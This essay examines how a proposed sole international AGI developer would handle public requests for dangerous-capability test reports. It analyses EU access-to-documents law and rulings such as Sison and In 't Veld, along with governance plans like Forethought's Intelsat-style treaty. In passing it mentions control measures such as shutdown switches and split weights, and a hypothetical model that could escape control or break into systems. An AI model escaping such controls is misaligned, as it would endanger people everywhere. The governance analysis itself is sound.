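# Public Access to Documents and Secrecy about Dangerous AI Capabilities in International Bodies

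## An international AI developer and the problem of its secrets

Many public bodies must give outsiders a right of access to their documents. A person can ask for a document without giving a reason, and the body must hand it over unless an exception applies. Security is one of the most common exceptions. Several authors have proposed giving a single international organisation the exclusive right to build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). This sole developer would be a public body, and it would also hold technical information that could do great harm in the wrong hands.

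No international AI developer exists. A 1946 plan for a similar body, an international atomic authority, never took effect. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) found that no international organisation was running a leading AI project in mid-2025, and neither was any national government, as far as the public knew. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across nearly all kinds of mental work.) Private companies build the leading models. Evidence about how a sole developer would treat its documents therefore has to come from bodies that partly resemble it: EU institutions, organisations that handle other dangerous knowledge, and AI companies and their regulators.

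Suppose, though, that a sole developer did exist and had just trained a new model. Before deploying it, the staff test it and find that it can break into well-defended computer systems with little human help. They write a report, and a journalist hears about it and asks for a copy.

The journalist's claim rests on who bears the risk. If the model escapes control or a criminal steals it, people everywhere may suffer, including people whose governments had no part in building it. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, argues from this shared risk that a joint AI project should answer to all of humanity, not to shareholders or one country's citizens. Nobody can hold a developer to account without knowing what its model can do, which safeguards held, and whether the managers kept using the model after they saw the results.

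The security officer is concerned about attackers and thieves reading a full report. It would show which defences failed and which instructions and tools brought out the model's ability. An attacker with a weaker model could try the same steps, and a thief would learn that this model is worth stealing.

Those who want a test record kept secret and those who want it released can both be right. A success rate alone is of very little use to an attacker. The log of a successful break-in is much more useful, but it is also the best evidence a sceptical expert could have that the testers did their work honestly.

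### The organisation and what it would hold

States create an intergovernmental organisation by treaty and govern it through a board or council, while hired staff run it from day to day. Votes may be equal or weighted by each state's financial contribution. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is one example. Its convention gives it privileges, immunities and direct government funding. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, these insulate it from political pressure better than any national laboratory is insulated. Immunity also makes it harder for journalists to obtain documents, because national courts generally cannot order such an organisation to open its files. National freedom-of-information laws bind national authorities, so outsiders have a right of access only where the organisation's own rules create one, as an EU regulation does for the EU's institutions.

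The developer's most valuable asset would be its model weights, the numbers set during training that make up the finished model. Theft is a serious worry because the weights are, as Brundage puts it, "just a list of numbers", and anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run the model, without the developer's safeguards if they prefer. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training AI more cheaply or making it more capable. A researcher can memorize one and take it elsewhere, and it will also help with later models. Brundage suggests trying to divide such knowledge among separate teams so that a single person could leak only part of it, but he concedes that too much division might make it impossible to win outsiders' trust.

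The journalist wants the report of a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can give real help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Results like these serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to produce safety cases, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that AI developers submit one before a large training run begins. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that a project under the US government alone pass formal checkpoints, each with its own safety case. The project's technical staff would also have to report any worrying new ability at once to its leadership, internal auditors and risk-monitoring team, who are all insiders.

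She wants early reporting because the danger starts before a model is released. Developers use their own models internally first, and sometimes never release them. During this internal deployment, a thief can take the weights or staff can misuse the model. Anyone with an account can test a released model against the company's claims, but for a model in internal deployment, outsiders may have only the developer's own documents to rely on.

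### "Intelsat for AGI"

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a January research note from the research organisation Forethought, sets out an unusually concrete plan for a sole developer and ends with a draft treaty in plain English. Its author calls it work in progress, is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, and only tentatively thinks the project desirable. The argument for a monopoly is largely that it would allow more time. Developers in a race are under strong pressure not to stop, whereas one with no close rival could slow down or pause for months at the dangerous points. It could also guard the model weights more easily.

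The name comes from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members.

Nine countries would found the AI version. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence in the Five Eyes pact, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but the note leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. China and other countries could join later as investors, and companies could buy non-voting shares.

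Votes follow shares, of which the United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders a combined 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that refrain from large training runs of their own and from attacks on members, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most questions need a simple majority, so the United States could settle them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an overview published alongside the note, says the United States would "call the shots day to day".

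Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote. If every share carried a vote, the American 52% and the other founders' 15% would together make 67%, just over the threshold. The note also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine countries. The draft treaty leaves out this requirement. Under the treaty's wording, the United States could in principle carry a major decision against every other founder if it found about 15 percentage points of support elsewhere.

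The ban on rival projects is also weaker in the treaty than in the note. In the note, members agree to ban all training of frontier models (the most capable models of the day) outside the project. The treaty instead has a licensing rule, under which a member may train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, only if the organisation approves and can check that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way.

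The organisation would contract development out to one or more companies (the note mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and would own what they produced. Half of the computing would be in the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the engineering allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, so that unlocking the model would take two-thirds of them. The switches and divided weights would guard against the United States seizing the project, while very strong information security would guard against everyone else.

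The draft treaty contains no duty to publish and no right of access. Members vote by supermajority on when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, but the public would learn from a vote to deploy only that the model exists, not how it performed in tests. Members must also agree on a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties each increase in ability to tests and safeguards, but no clause requires them to show the policy or the test results to anyone. The preamble defines "safe" models as extensively tested ones but does not mention who may read the test results.

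Releasing a test report is not on the list of major decisions either, so under the treaty's rules a simple majority would decide it, which means the United States would. Even member states get no express right to documents. Their listed benefits are profits, influence and the chance to buy advanced chips. The original Intelsat gave its members free access to all inventions, technical data and information. In its study of Intelsat, Forethought expects less sharing this time because AGI would have far more important military uses. It raises the possibility of giving full technical access only to a small founding group.

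The draft is short and leaves out a great deal, so the lack of an access policy need not mean that anyone at Forethought wants a secretive organisation. The organisation's board could adopt a policy later, but the same majority could also withdraw it, perhaps in the same week that a journalist requested documents.

### Rival designs

The other proposals differ widely on secrecy. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the world's only advanced AI facility and one of the most secure places on Earth. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and sign non-disclosure agreements with prison as a possible penalty. The consortium would vet its research before sharing it even with researchers from signatory countries, because a technique that lets a small, safer model match a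 big one could make the biggest existing models far more powerful if it leaked.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, as proof that secrets can be kept, since it employed some 130,000 people at its peak. Bostrom draws a less comfortable lesson from the project, which is that such effective secrecy also excluded people whose job was oversight. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the project existed, and Harry Truman was not told about it while he was vice president.

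"CERN for AI" is the most popular label for an international AI developer, and the vaguest. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, suggested the idea publicly in Geneva in 2017. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) notes that it is still unclear whether such a body should train frontier models, study safety or build useful applications. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a "CERN of AI". *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece in Science|Business, argued that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

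*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest European blueprint. It treats secrecy as an exception that needs a security reason, and hiding information without one as a warning sign that could end a research programme. The institution would disclose what its models can do, even during training, and publish safety assessments and parts of its internal audits. More sensitive programmes would go into a higher security tier. The institution would have no monopoly, and it would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body, so the EU's access rules would cover it.

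Brundage's version comes closer to a sole developer because it would gradually merge the leading efforts into one. He says that securing the model weights means keeping them secret, but that the project as a whole can be secure without being secret. He argues that too much secrecy would cut the designers off from outside criticism and lead other countries to suspect a race.

Bostrom would rather leave AGI to one or more companies that investors all over the world could buy shares in. He expects a firm embedded in civil society to be more transparent than a project run by the security services, and a stock-market listing brings disclosure duties. The gain for the journalist is uncertain, because those duties serve investors. Bostrom also counts them among the drawbacks of going public, since competitors read the filings too, and he mentions Bermuda and the Cayman Islands as places where a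 listed company would have less to disclose. He worries, by contrast, that an international project could not keep the secrets that matter, because its staff would come from all over the world and some might have diplomatic protection.

### What a monopoly changes

AI companies keep secrets today, but outsiders can compare them with their rivals. Brundage describes several firms at fairly similar levels of ability, with people moving back and forth between them. When one firm announces that its model cannot do something dangerous, outsiders can look at what a rival's model of the same generation does, and a government with no stake in either firm can question both. If a sole developer announced that its hacking tests had found nothing alarming, no comparable model would exist on which to repeat them.

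Under Forethought's plan, the governments with the most power to inspect the AI developer would also own it and share its profits. The organisation would also license large training runs elsewhere, so it would regulate anyone whose model might serve as a comparison. A government outside the project might suspect a secret, but it would be neither well informed nor free to speak, because members would vote on which countries are in good standing, and a country that lost that status would lose its AI trade. Forethought's series also raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could grow into a de facto world government, if AI speeds up its own development enough.

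The developer would still have some internal checks. The founders would hold the switches and their parts of the weights because they do not entirely trust the United States, and a founder that thought a model unsafe could withhold its part. These checks help when the founders disagree, but they would not help a journalist get information that all the founders prefer to keep secret.

A monopoly would remove one reason for secrecy. Companies hide things partly to stay ahead of competitors, as Brundage observes, and a sole developer would have no competitors. It could publish safety methods and embarrassing test results that a company would keep to itself. But it would have to guard its algorithmic secrets for as long as anyone outside had enough computing power to use them, because keeping them secret would help stop an illegal project from catching up.

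## The right of access to documents and the security exception

Under Forethought's draft treaty, the journalist who asks for the sole developer's test report has no legal claim to it, though she would have one if an EU body held the report. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) starts from the principle that all the EU institutions' documents should be open. A single article lists the exceptions, and the courts have spent two decades working out how much an institution must prove to refuse access on security grounds.

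### Making a request

Any EU citizen has the right of access, as does any person or organisation based in a member state. Institutions may also give documents to people elsewhere, but the regulation does not oblige them to. A journalist in Lisbon could therefore insist on an answer, while one in Nairobi would depend on the institution's discretion, even though a dangerous AI model might threaten both equally.

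A document is "any content whatever its medium" that concerns the institution's policies, activities or decisions. The definition covers emails, recordings and text messages as well as paper. It would also cover the logs of an AI model's tests and arguably the model's weights, though an institution would easily find grounds to refuse access to the weights.

The institution must also possess the document, having either written or received it. This condition could defeat a request to a developer that works through contractors, as Forethought proposes. If a contractor ran the hacking tests and only described the results to the developer's board at a meeting, the developer might never possess the written report.

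The 2001 regulation binds the Parliament, the Council (where the member states' governments meet) and the Commission (the EU's executive), and calls on the agencies they create to apply the same principles. Article 15 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union now extends the duty to all the Union's institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. The Court of Justice, the European Central Bank and the European Investment Bank are partly exempt and must give access only to documents about their administrative work. States that wanted to shield the core work of an AI developer could copy this exemption.

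A request can go through two rounds. The applicant first writes to the institution and describes the document precisely enough for staff to find it. Within 15 working days of registering the request, the institution must release the document or explain its refusal in writing. In exceptional cases, such as when the document is very long, the institution may take another 15 working days. An applicant who gets a refusal or no answer can make a confirmatory application, which asks the institution to reconsider under the same time limits. If the applicant and the institution both used all the time allowed, the second answer would arrive about fifteen weeks after the first request.

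If the institution refuses a second time or again fails to reply, the applicant can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies but whose recommendations are not binding. She can also sue the institution in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The judges may read the withheld document, but they do not give it to the applicant during the case.

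If an exception covers only some passages of a document, the institution must redact those and release the rest. An exception applies only for as long as the content needs protection, usually for 30 years at most, although it can last longer for classified material or to protect privacy or commercial interests.

### Which exceptions allow balancing

Several exceptions require an institution to refuse a document unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. They cover documents whose release would undermine commercial interests, court proceedings, legal advice, or the purpose of an inspection, investigation or audit, and internal papers whose release would "seriously undermine" the institution's decision-making. Applicants sometimes win on public interest grounds. In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have released technical standards on toy safety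 because the public interest in disclosure overrode the exception. The European Parliament's *Report on public access to documents* (2026) cites this ruling.

Article 4(1)(a) protects public security, defence and military matters, international relations, and the financial, monetary or economic policy of the EU or a member state. These exceptions are absolute, so if disclosure would undermine one of these interests, the institution must refuse access, however much the public would gain from reading the document.

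The choice of exception can therefore decide a case. Suppose an AI developer's internal audit finds that managers ignored a warning about their model. If the developer withholds the audit to protect its auditing process, a journalist can argue that the public's need to know outweighs that protection, but if it withholds the audit because the contents would help attackers, she can only dispute whether the contents would help them.

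### Proving harm to security

In October 2002 the Council put José Maria Sison, a Filipino communist leader living in Utrecht, on a list of suspected terrorists whose assets EU countries had to freeze. He asked for the documents behind the decision and for the names of the states that had supplied them. The Council refused both requests in a two-page decision, arguing that disclosure would help suspects to frustrate the authorities' work and would damage cooperation with other countries.

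The Court of Justice upheld the Council's refusal to disclose documents in *Sison v Council* (2007). It gave institutions wide discretion to judge whether a disclosure would undermine public security or the other interests in Article 4(1)(a). Judges leave it to the institution to decide whether disclosure would be dangerous, and check only that it followed the procedure, gave reasons, stated the facts accurately, made no manifest error of assessment and did not misuse its powers.

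The Court relied partly on the regulation's drafting history. An early Commission proposal would have allowed these exceptions only where disclosure could "significantly undermine" the protected interest, and a parliamentary committee proposed similar wording, but lawmakers adopted neither version. The Court concluded that lawmakers had chosen general criteria, which give the institution more discretion and narrow judicial review.

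Sison also argued that he needed the documents to defend himself. The Court replied that the regulation serves the general public, so an applicant's personal interest in a document has no bearing on whether its release would harm security. If he had a right to know the case against him, he would have to enforce it by other means. The Court also accepted the brevity of the two-page decision, since a fuller explanation could have revealed the information that the Council was protecting.

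The Council won even though the lower court had made a factual mistake. That court had reasoned as though the documents came from governments outside the EU, when they came from member states, and this mistake undermined much of its reasoning on international relations. The Court of Justice let the result stand because one absolute exception is enough to refuse access, and the public security exception applied.

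The most natural argument for access to an AI developer's test reports is Brundage's point that everyone shares the risk. This would be a serious reason to disclose under an exception that allows balancing, but under the security exception, *Sison* would bar both the institution and the court from considering it once the institution had shown that disclosure would cause harm.

Applicants have since gained some ground on the requirement to show harm. In July 2009 Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, asked the Council to release an opinion by its own lawyers on planned negotiations with the United States. The negotiations were about giving the US Treasury access to financial messaging data to track terrorist funds. The Council released part of the opinion and said that releasing the rest would reveal the EU's negotiating position and, where the lawyers had been critical,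 give the Americans something to exploit.

The General Court let the Council withhold the document's passages on the content of the proposed agreement and the negotiating instructions, which could have revealed the EU's objectives. The remaining passages dealt with the treaty article on which the EU should base the negotiations, a choice that affected the Parliament's powers. The court found that fear of exposing a disagreement between EU institutions in these passages did not amount to harm to international relations.

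On appeal, in *Council v In 't Veld* (2014), the Court of Justice agreed. An institution refusing access must explain how disclosure "could specifically and actually undermine" the protected interest, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable and "not purely hypothetical". It is not enough that the document deals with a sensitive subject. The Court confirmed that this harm test applies to the absolute exceptions too.

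The Council objected that the General Court had taken over the Council's role by demanding proof, contrary to *Sison*. The Court of Justice disagreed. It repeated the limits on judicial review from *Sison* almost word for word and said that the General Court had stayed within them, because it had examined only the reasons the Council gave. The two rulings are compatible because judges defer to an institution's assessment of danger only once the institution has produced one that connects the particular passage to the particular harm.

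The Court of Justice also accepted that earlier publicity matters. A European Parliament resolution had already made public the institutions' disagreement over the legal basis. The Council complained that the Parliament had revealed this unlawfully, but the judges replied that any unlawfulness made no difference to whether releasing the document would now do harm.

Access Info Europe (2014), a Madrid group that campaigns for open government, obtained a leaked note in which the Council's secretariat concluded that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to demonstrate specific and actual harm.

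Still, *In 't Veld* may be a poor guide to AI cases. The disputed passages concerned a question of EU law, on which judges are experts, and the Council's claim of harm was vague. If a security officer explains that describing a failed safeguard would help someone defeat the same safeguard elsewhere, few judges could call this obviously wrong. A developer that wrote such explanations carefully could satisfy the harm test and then rely on *Sison* for everything else.

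### Stronger rights where institutions make law

The right of access is much stronger when the EU is making law. In *Sweden and Turco v Council* (2008), a dispute over an opinion by the Council's lawyers on a draft asylum directive, the Court of Justice held that institutions should in principle disclose legal advice on legislation. It reasoned that citizens must be able to find out the considerations behind a law to exercise their democratic rights properly.

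The Court relied on *Turco* five years later in *Council v Access Info Europe* (2013). Access Info Europe had asked for a note listing the changes that several member states wanted to make to the access regulation. The Council released the proposals but redacted the names of the states that had made them. It argued that if voters knew which government had proposed what, public pressure would leave the delegations less room to compromise and, above all, make it hard for any government to propose restricting openness.

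The General Court thought that governments should face this pressure. It said that those who propose changes to a law should be accountable for them, and that the public can understand that negotiators may later change their opening positions. The organisation Statewatch had put the unredacted note online on the day the Council's staff wrote it, and the General Court found that the leak had not harmed the negotiations. The Court of Justice dismissed the Council's appeal.

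Two things helped Access Info Europe that would not help someone requesting an AI test report. The Council had relied on the decision-making exception, which requires serious harm and allows balancing, and the document belonged to a legislative procedure. Sison had also argued that his documents fed into legislation, but the Court of Justice answered that even if they did, this would not weaken the security exception.

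A sole developer would nevertheless do some work resembling law-making. Under Forethought's draft treaty, for example, it would license large training runs in its member countries. Under the regulation, a document is legislative if it was drawn up in the course of adopting acts that legally bind the member states. If similar wording covered the developer, outsiders would have a stronger claim to the documents used to draw up a general licensing rule than to the test results of any one model.

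Even in law-making, access often comes too late. Journalists and a media outlet asked the Council for documents on the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two EU laws on large online platforms. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, told a Council working party in October 2026 that her office had found the Council's evidence of serious harm insufficient in both cases. The applicants eventually got access, but by then, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudswoman calls for overhaul of outdated public access to documents law*, the documents were no longer useful for public debate.

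### Documents that nobody kept

In April 2021 The New York Times reported that Commission President von der Leyen had been exchanging texts and calls for a month with the chief executive of Pfizer, from which the Commission was buying COVID-19 vaccines. Matina Stevi, who wrote the article, asked the Commission for the texts in May 2022. In its final answer six months later, the Commission said it did not hold any.

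When an EU institution says it does not hold a document, the EU courts presume this is true unless the applicant produces evidence to the contrary. The applicants did so in *Stevi and NYT v. European Commission* (2025). Stevi had her article and transcripts of her interviews, including one in which Pfizer's chief executive described exchanging text messages with the Commission's President. The EU's auditors had also complained that they received no information about the preliminary talks on the EU's biggest vaccine contract. The General Court found this evidence sufficient and added that an institution cannot escape its duties by saying it no longer has a document it once held.

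The Commission then had to give a plausible explanation of what had happened to the messages, and it had none. At the hearing, its lawyers could not say where the President's office had looked or whether anyone had asked her about the texts. They assumed that she had changed phones since the request, because security rules require it, but could not say whether the old phone's contents were on the new one. The Commission had also argued that staff register only messages with important, lasting information, but it never explained why texts with a supplier during the vaccine purchases did not qualify.

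The right of access depends on records, so the General Court held that institutions must, as far as possible, create and keep documentation of their activities in a predictable and non-arbitrary way. *Inconsistent and Imprecise Explanations*, a commentary in the journal European Papers, calls the ruling "an unequivocal win" for supporters of transparency. That description is right about the law. The judges annulled the refusal and ordered the Commission to pay the costs, which was all that Stevi and the newspaper had asked for, but their order did not lead to the release of any messages.

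The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, which Anjinho signed in June 2026, revealed how the Commission had handled another message. On 28 or 29 January 2024 the French President wrote to von der Leyen on the messaging app Signal about a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur. Her phone was set to delete messages after a certain time. The Commission registered a request for the message on 31 January and passed the request to her office on 2 February, but nobody there dealt with it for 15 months.

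By July 2025 the message was gone. Citing security, the Commission would not reveal how long the phone kept messages, so the Ombudsman could not establish whether it had disappeared before or after the request. She called the handling of the request maladministration. She suggested that the Commission preserve any document as soon as somebody asks for it, and keep its members' messages with heads of government for a reasonable period. The Commission had until 3 September 2026 to reply in detail.

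The Commission argued that the message only repeated a known French position. Anjinho pointed out that neither she nor a court could easily check this with the message gone. The Commission's security argument was more reasonable. Its specialists had recommended automatic deletion to limit the damage from a leak or a cyberattack. An AI developer could make the same case more strongly, since its staff's conversations about training methods would be valuable to thieves. Yet those conversations might also be the only record of why the managers kept using a model after a worrying test. The developer could keep them in a secure archive, where they would be safer than on a phone and still available to a later investigator.

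### Delays and calls for reform

Initial requests to the Commission for documents fell from 7,410 in 2022 to 6,938 in 2024, according to the European Parliament's report, while confirmatory applications, which ask the Commission to reconsider its answer, rose from 418 to 641. After reconsidering, the Commission granted full or partial access in 51% of cases in 2022, 85% in 2023 and 60% in 2024. The Parliament's civil liberties committee, which adopted the report by 72 votes to 1, blames careless first assessments. That is a fair inference, although these percentages include cases in which the Commission released only a heavily redacted document.

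Deadlines have little effect in practice. In 85% of the cases under review the Commission decided late, and in 60% it was more than 60 working days late. The regulation sets no penalty for missing a deadline, and an institution has to defend its silence only if the applicant goes to the Ombudsman or to court. The committee considers litigation slow and expensive enough to deter most people. The Parliament answers requests for its own documents in about nine working days on average, so faster replies are possible, at least for a body that publishes much of its work anyway.

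The Ombudsman's caseload has grown too. Her office handled nearly 3,500 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before, and opened 492 inquiries, according to the campaign group The Good Lobby's summary, *Complaints surge as report raises concerns over fast-track law-making* (2026). The Ombudsman told a conference of journalists that access to documents accounted for 32% of the inquiries. Anjinho attributes the increase partly to greater awareness of citizens' rights and partly to AI tools that direct people to her office, so it does not prove that EU bodies have become more secretive.

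In her October 2026 speech she called for an overhaul of the regulation, which she said lawmakers had written for "a world of paper files and physical archives". She complained of unclear rules, long delays, and exceptions that institutions apply too broadly and justify too vaguely. One of her open cases tests the absolute exceptions. According to The Brussels Times, the Council has refused to release 14 documents containing minutes of its working party on Africa, citing public security and international relations for all of them and defence for half.

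The Commission proposed changes to the access rules in 2008 and 2011, but the institutions could not agree, and the Commission withdrew both proposals in October 2025. It had revised its own internal rules in 2024. Critics say the new internal rules narrow the meaning of "document" and add reasons not to register or release one, and challenges to them are pending before the General Court. The Parliament's committee wants a new proposal that narrows the exceptions and adds sanctions for breaking the rules. It also wants an independent mechanism to review what officials classify, because it thinks they classify too much.

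### The journalist's request

Suppose the AI developer is an EU Joint Undertaking, the legal form that Petropoulos and colleagues propose, and the journalist lives in Lisbon. She has a right of access, and the test report is plainly a document, which she can identify by the model's name and the month of the test. If the developer denies having the report, she needs evidence to rebut the denial. Stevi had interviews on the record, but a journalist whose only evidence is an anonymous tip may have to choose between rebutting the denial and protecting her source.

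The developer will probably admit that the report exists but refuse access to it on grounds of public security. It may also cite international relations if foreign governments contributed to the tests. If a company had written the report, commercial interests would be another ground for refusal, and general presumptions of non-disclosure that cover whole classes of documents would also apply. If officials had classified the report, a special procedure would apply, and whoever supplied the secret material could block its release.

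In her confirmatory application she should ask for the report passage by passage, because a blanket refusal is the easiest kind to challenge. She will not get the log of the successful break-ins or the instructions that produced them, because an attacker could repeat the steps, and that harm is highly specific and foreseeable. She is also very unlikely to get the list of failed safeguards while they remain broken. Once the developer has repaired them, the grounds for secrecy weaken, and she can apply again.

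The success rate is the most doubtful item. She can argue that a percentage gives an attacker nothing to use. If newspapers have already reported that the model is an exceptional hacker, she can also rely on *In 't Veld* to argue that confirming it would do little further harm. The developer will answer that an official figure would help thieves choose which model to steal. A court would decide only whether the developer's assessment was manifestly wrong, not which side had the better argument. She would probably win if the only justification for refusal were a stock phrase about security, but lose if it were two carefully reasoned paragraphs.

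Her best chance of access is the pages on what the managers did next. If they knew the results and kept the model running inside the organisation, their discussion looks like ordinary internal decision-making. The developer would then have to show that disclosure would cause serious harm and weigh that harm against the considerable public interest. But managers who discuss a dangerous model mention what it can do, so the developer could redact those sentences on security grounds. The released pages might then contain only a date, a list of people present and a decision without its reasons.

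Winning in court would not get her the report either. EU judges can annul a refusal, but they cannot order the institution to release the document, and the institution could refuse again with better reasons. In 't Veld waited almost five years from her request to the final judgment, and Stevi waited three. An AI developer would have replaced the model several times in either period.

### International organisations outside the EU

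An EU Joint Undertaking is the favourable case for public access. Most proposals for a sole developer would put it outside the EU, where Regulation 1049/2001 does not apply and access would depend on the developer's own rules. The World Bank has gone further than most existing organisations in granting access. Under a policy in force since July 2010, it releases any information it holds that is not covered by a list of exceptions. If the Bank refuses a request, the applicant can appeal to a committee of its own staff and then to a panel of outside experts.

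That panel hears only complaints that the Bank broke its own policy. An applicant who accepts that an exception applies, but argues that the public interest should override it, can appeal only to the staff committee. The exceptions include security and safety, and information that member countries supply in confidence. The Bank can also withhold documents it would normally release if it decides that the harm would outweigh the benefits. Unlike an applicant in the EU, who can go to the General Court, an applicant to the Bank cannot take the panel's decision to a court.

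In 2017 David Kaye, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, reported to the General Assembly that the organisation had no access policy covering all of its parts, though some, such as the UN Environment Programme, had written their own. Elsewhere in the UN, a journalist who wanted a document had no procedure to follow and nobody to appeal to, so she had to rely on the press office or a leak.

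## Company risk reports held by a public authority

So far the journalist has been asking a public body for a report its own staff wrote. But companies write most of the reports on today's leading AI models, and authorities only receive copies. A sole developer that contracted out its work, as Forethought proposes, would also depend on documents that companies wrote. Some passages in these documents could help someone do harm, while others contain only information the company wants to keep from competitors.

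### Commercial secrets and security secrets

EU access law allows the public interest to outweigh commercial secrecy, which protects a firm, but treats security secrecy, which protects the public, as absolute.

A company does not lose its commercial protection by giving a document to a regulator. BioNTech gave the European Medicines Agency technical data about its vaccine when applying to market it. According to Chambers' *EU General Court technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed*, the General Court let the agency withhold the data because competitors could have used it to save time, staff and money. The court added that handing data to a regulator does not place it in the public domain, even if the data concerns the quality of a vaccine.

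Officials can cite both public security and commercial interests to withhold the same set of documents. In a case that reached the European Ombudsman, the European Commission found 14 documents, including a monitoring contract, and released parts of some of them. It withheld the rest, citing public security, international relations, personal data and the contractor's commercial interests.

The security and commercial exceptions could both apply to the same paragraph of an AI test report. Suppose a company's testers found a sequence of instructions that led a model to break into a bank's network. The company may have spent months developing the method and want to keep it from rivals, and a criminal could copy it. The price the company charged for the tests, by contrast, is purely a commercial matter. Since the security exception is absolute and is enough on its own to refuse access, officials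 have a good reason to cite it wherever they plausibly can and to use commercial interests only as a fallback.

A sole developer would inherit both claims from its contractors. It would have no competitors, but the contractors would compete for its next contract and perhaps sell other AI products. Under Forethought's plan, the developer would own what the contractors produced, which would weaken their claim to secrecy over the results but not over methods they brought from earlier work. The developer could avoid much of this problem by requiring contractors to give up commercial confidentiality for safety documents before they start work.

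### Refusing a whole class of documents

An EU institution must normally examine each document before refusing to release it. For certain classes of document, however, the courts allow a general presumption of non-disclosure, under which the institution may assume, without examining each document, that release would do harm.

The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* lists several classes of documents for which the courts have accepted a presumption against disclosure, including the Commission's files on state aid and company mergers, its pre-litigation correspondence with member states suspected of breaking EU law, and the files of ongoing investigations by the EU's anti-fraud office. In all these procedures, special rules give outsiders no access to the file and bind the Commission to confidentiality. The courts reasoned that letting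 anyone obtain the same file through an ordinary access request would make those rules pointless and harm the investigations.

Novis, a Slovak life insurer, asked for 19 documents from an investigation by the EU's insurance authority into Slovakia's national bank. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest May 2026* (2026) reports that the General Court recognised a new general presumption for such investigations on 6 May 2026. The court gave three reasons: the procedure was formal enough to show exactly which documents belonged to it, the Commission had given convincing grounds for expecting harm, and specific rules already limited disclosure.

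An applicant can still try to rebut a presumption by showing that it does not cover a particular document or that an overriding public interest requires disclosure. This is difficult for someone who has not read the document, especially when officials did not have to examine it either. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, complains that the courts have been "very understanding" of the Commission's wish to keep non-legislative documents from the public.

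### The risk report of X

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services every year. These risks include illegal content and harm to children, elections and fundamental rights. An independent auditor checks whether the platform complies with the law. The platform sends its risk report to the Commission. It must also publish the risk report within three months of receiving the audit report, but it may remove confidential information.

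The Commission received the first such report from X, formerly Twitter, on 14 September 2023. A journalist requested it twelve days later. In November the Commission refused, citing X's commercial interests, and the journalist asked it to reconsider. While that application was pending, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X, partly because of the report's contents. It refused again in June 2024, this time also citing the investigation. It relied on a general presumption against disclosure, so it did not assess whether the report's contents could be released.

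The journalist complained to the Ombudsman, whose staff read the report. On 15 November 2024 the Ombudsman told the Commission that using a general presumption here was unreasonable. On 27 November, the last day the law allowed, X published a redacted version. The journalist objected that "key parts" were missing, so the inquiry continued.

The Commission mainly argued that a DSA investigation resembles a competition case, in which the company under investigation may see the file, outsiders may not, and officials owe the company professional secrecy. Anjinho, the Ombudsman, pointed out in her November 2025 recommendation that the DSA requires platforms to publish these reports whether or not there is an investigation. A company therefore cannot expect all of its report to stay secret. She accepted that parts might be commercially sensitive, but someone would have to examine the reports to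 decide which parts.

The Commission had also argued that public reactions to the report might interfere with the auditors, who were still working when it refused access a second time. Anjinho replied that the three-month rule sets a deadline for publication but does not forbid earlier publication. The Commission had itself published details of its investigation before the audit ended. It later dropped the argument about interference with the auditors.

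In November 2025 the European Ombudsman recommended that the Commission assess the report individually and grant the widest possible access, including to passages that X had redacted. The Commission refused. The Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) sets out the Commission's further arguments, including that releasing a report before X had published it would take away X's right to remove confidential information. The Commission could have asked X which passages were sensitive, as the access regulation provides, but it objected that if X did not answer, officials would have to judge highly sensitive material themselves and X might sue.

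Anjinho answered that by this reasoning no institution could ever release a document that somebody else had written. Institutions must make their own assessment even when the company does reply. She was right about the law, but the Commission's fear of a lawsuit helps explain its behaviour. Officials may face an expensive case if they release a trade secret by mistake, but only criticism from the Ombudsman if they refuse too much.

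The Commission also warned that disclosure would damage the trust its dialogue with platforms depends on. Anjinho thought this unlikely, since platforms have a legal duty to cooperate and the Commission can fine those that do not. The objection would be stronger for a voluntary scheme, because companies could leave it.

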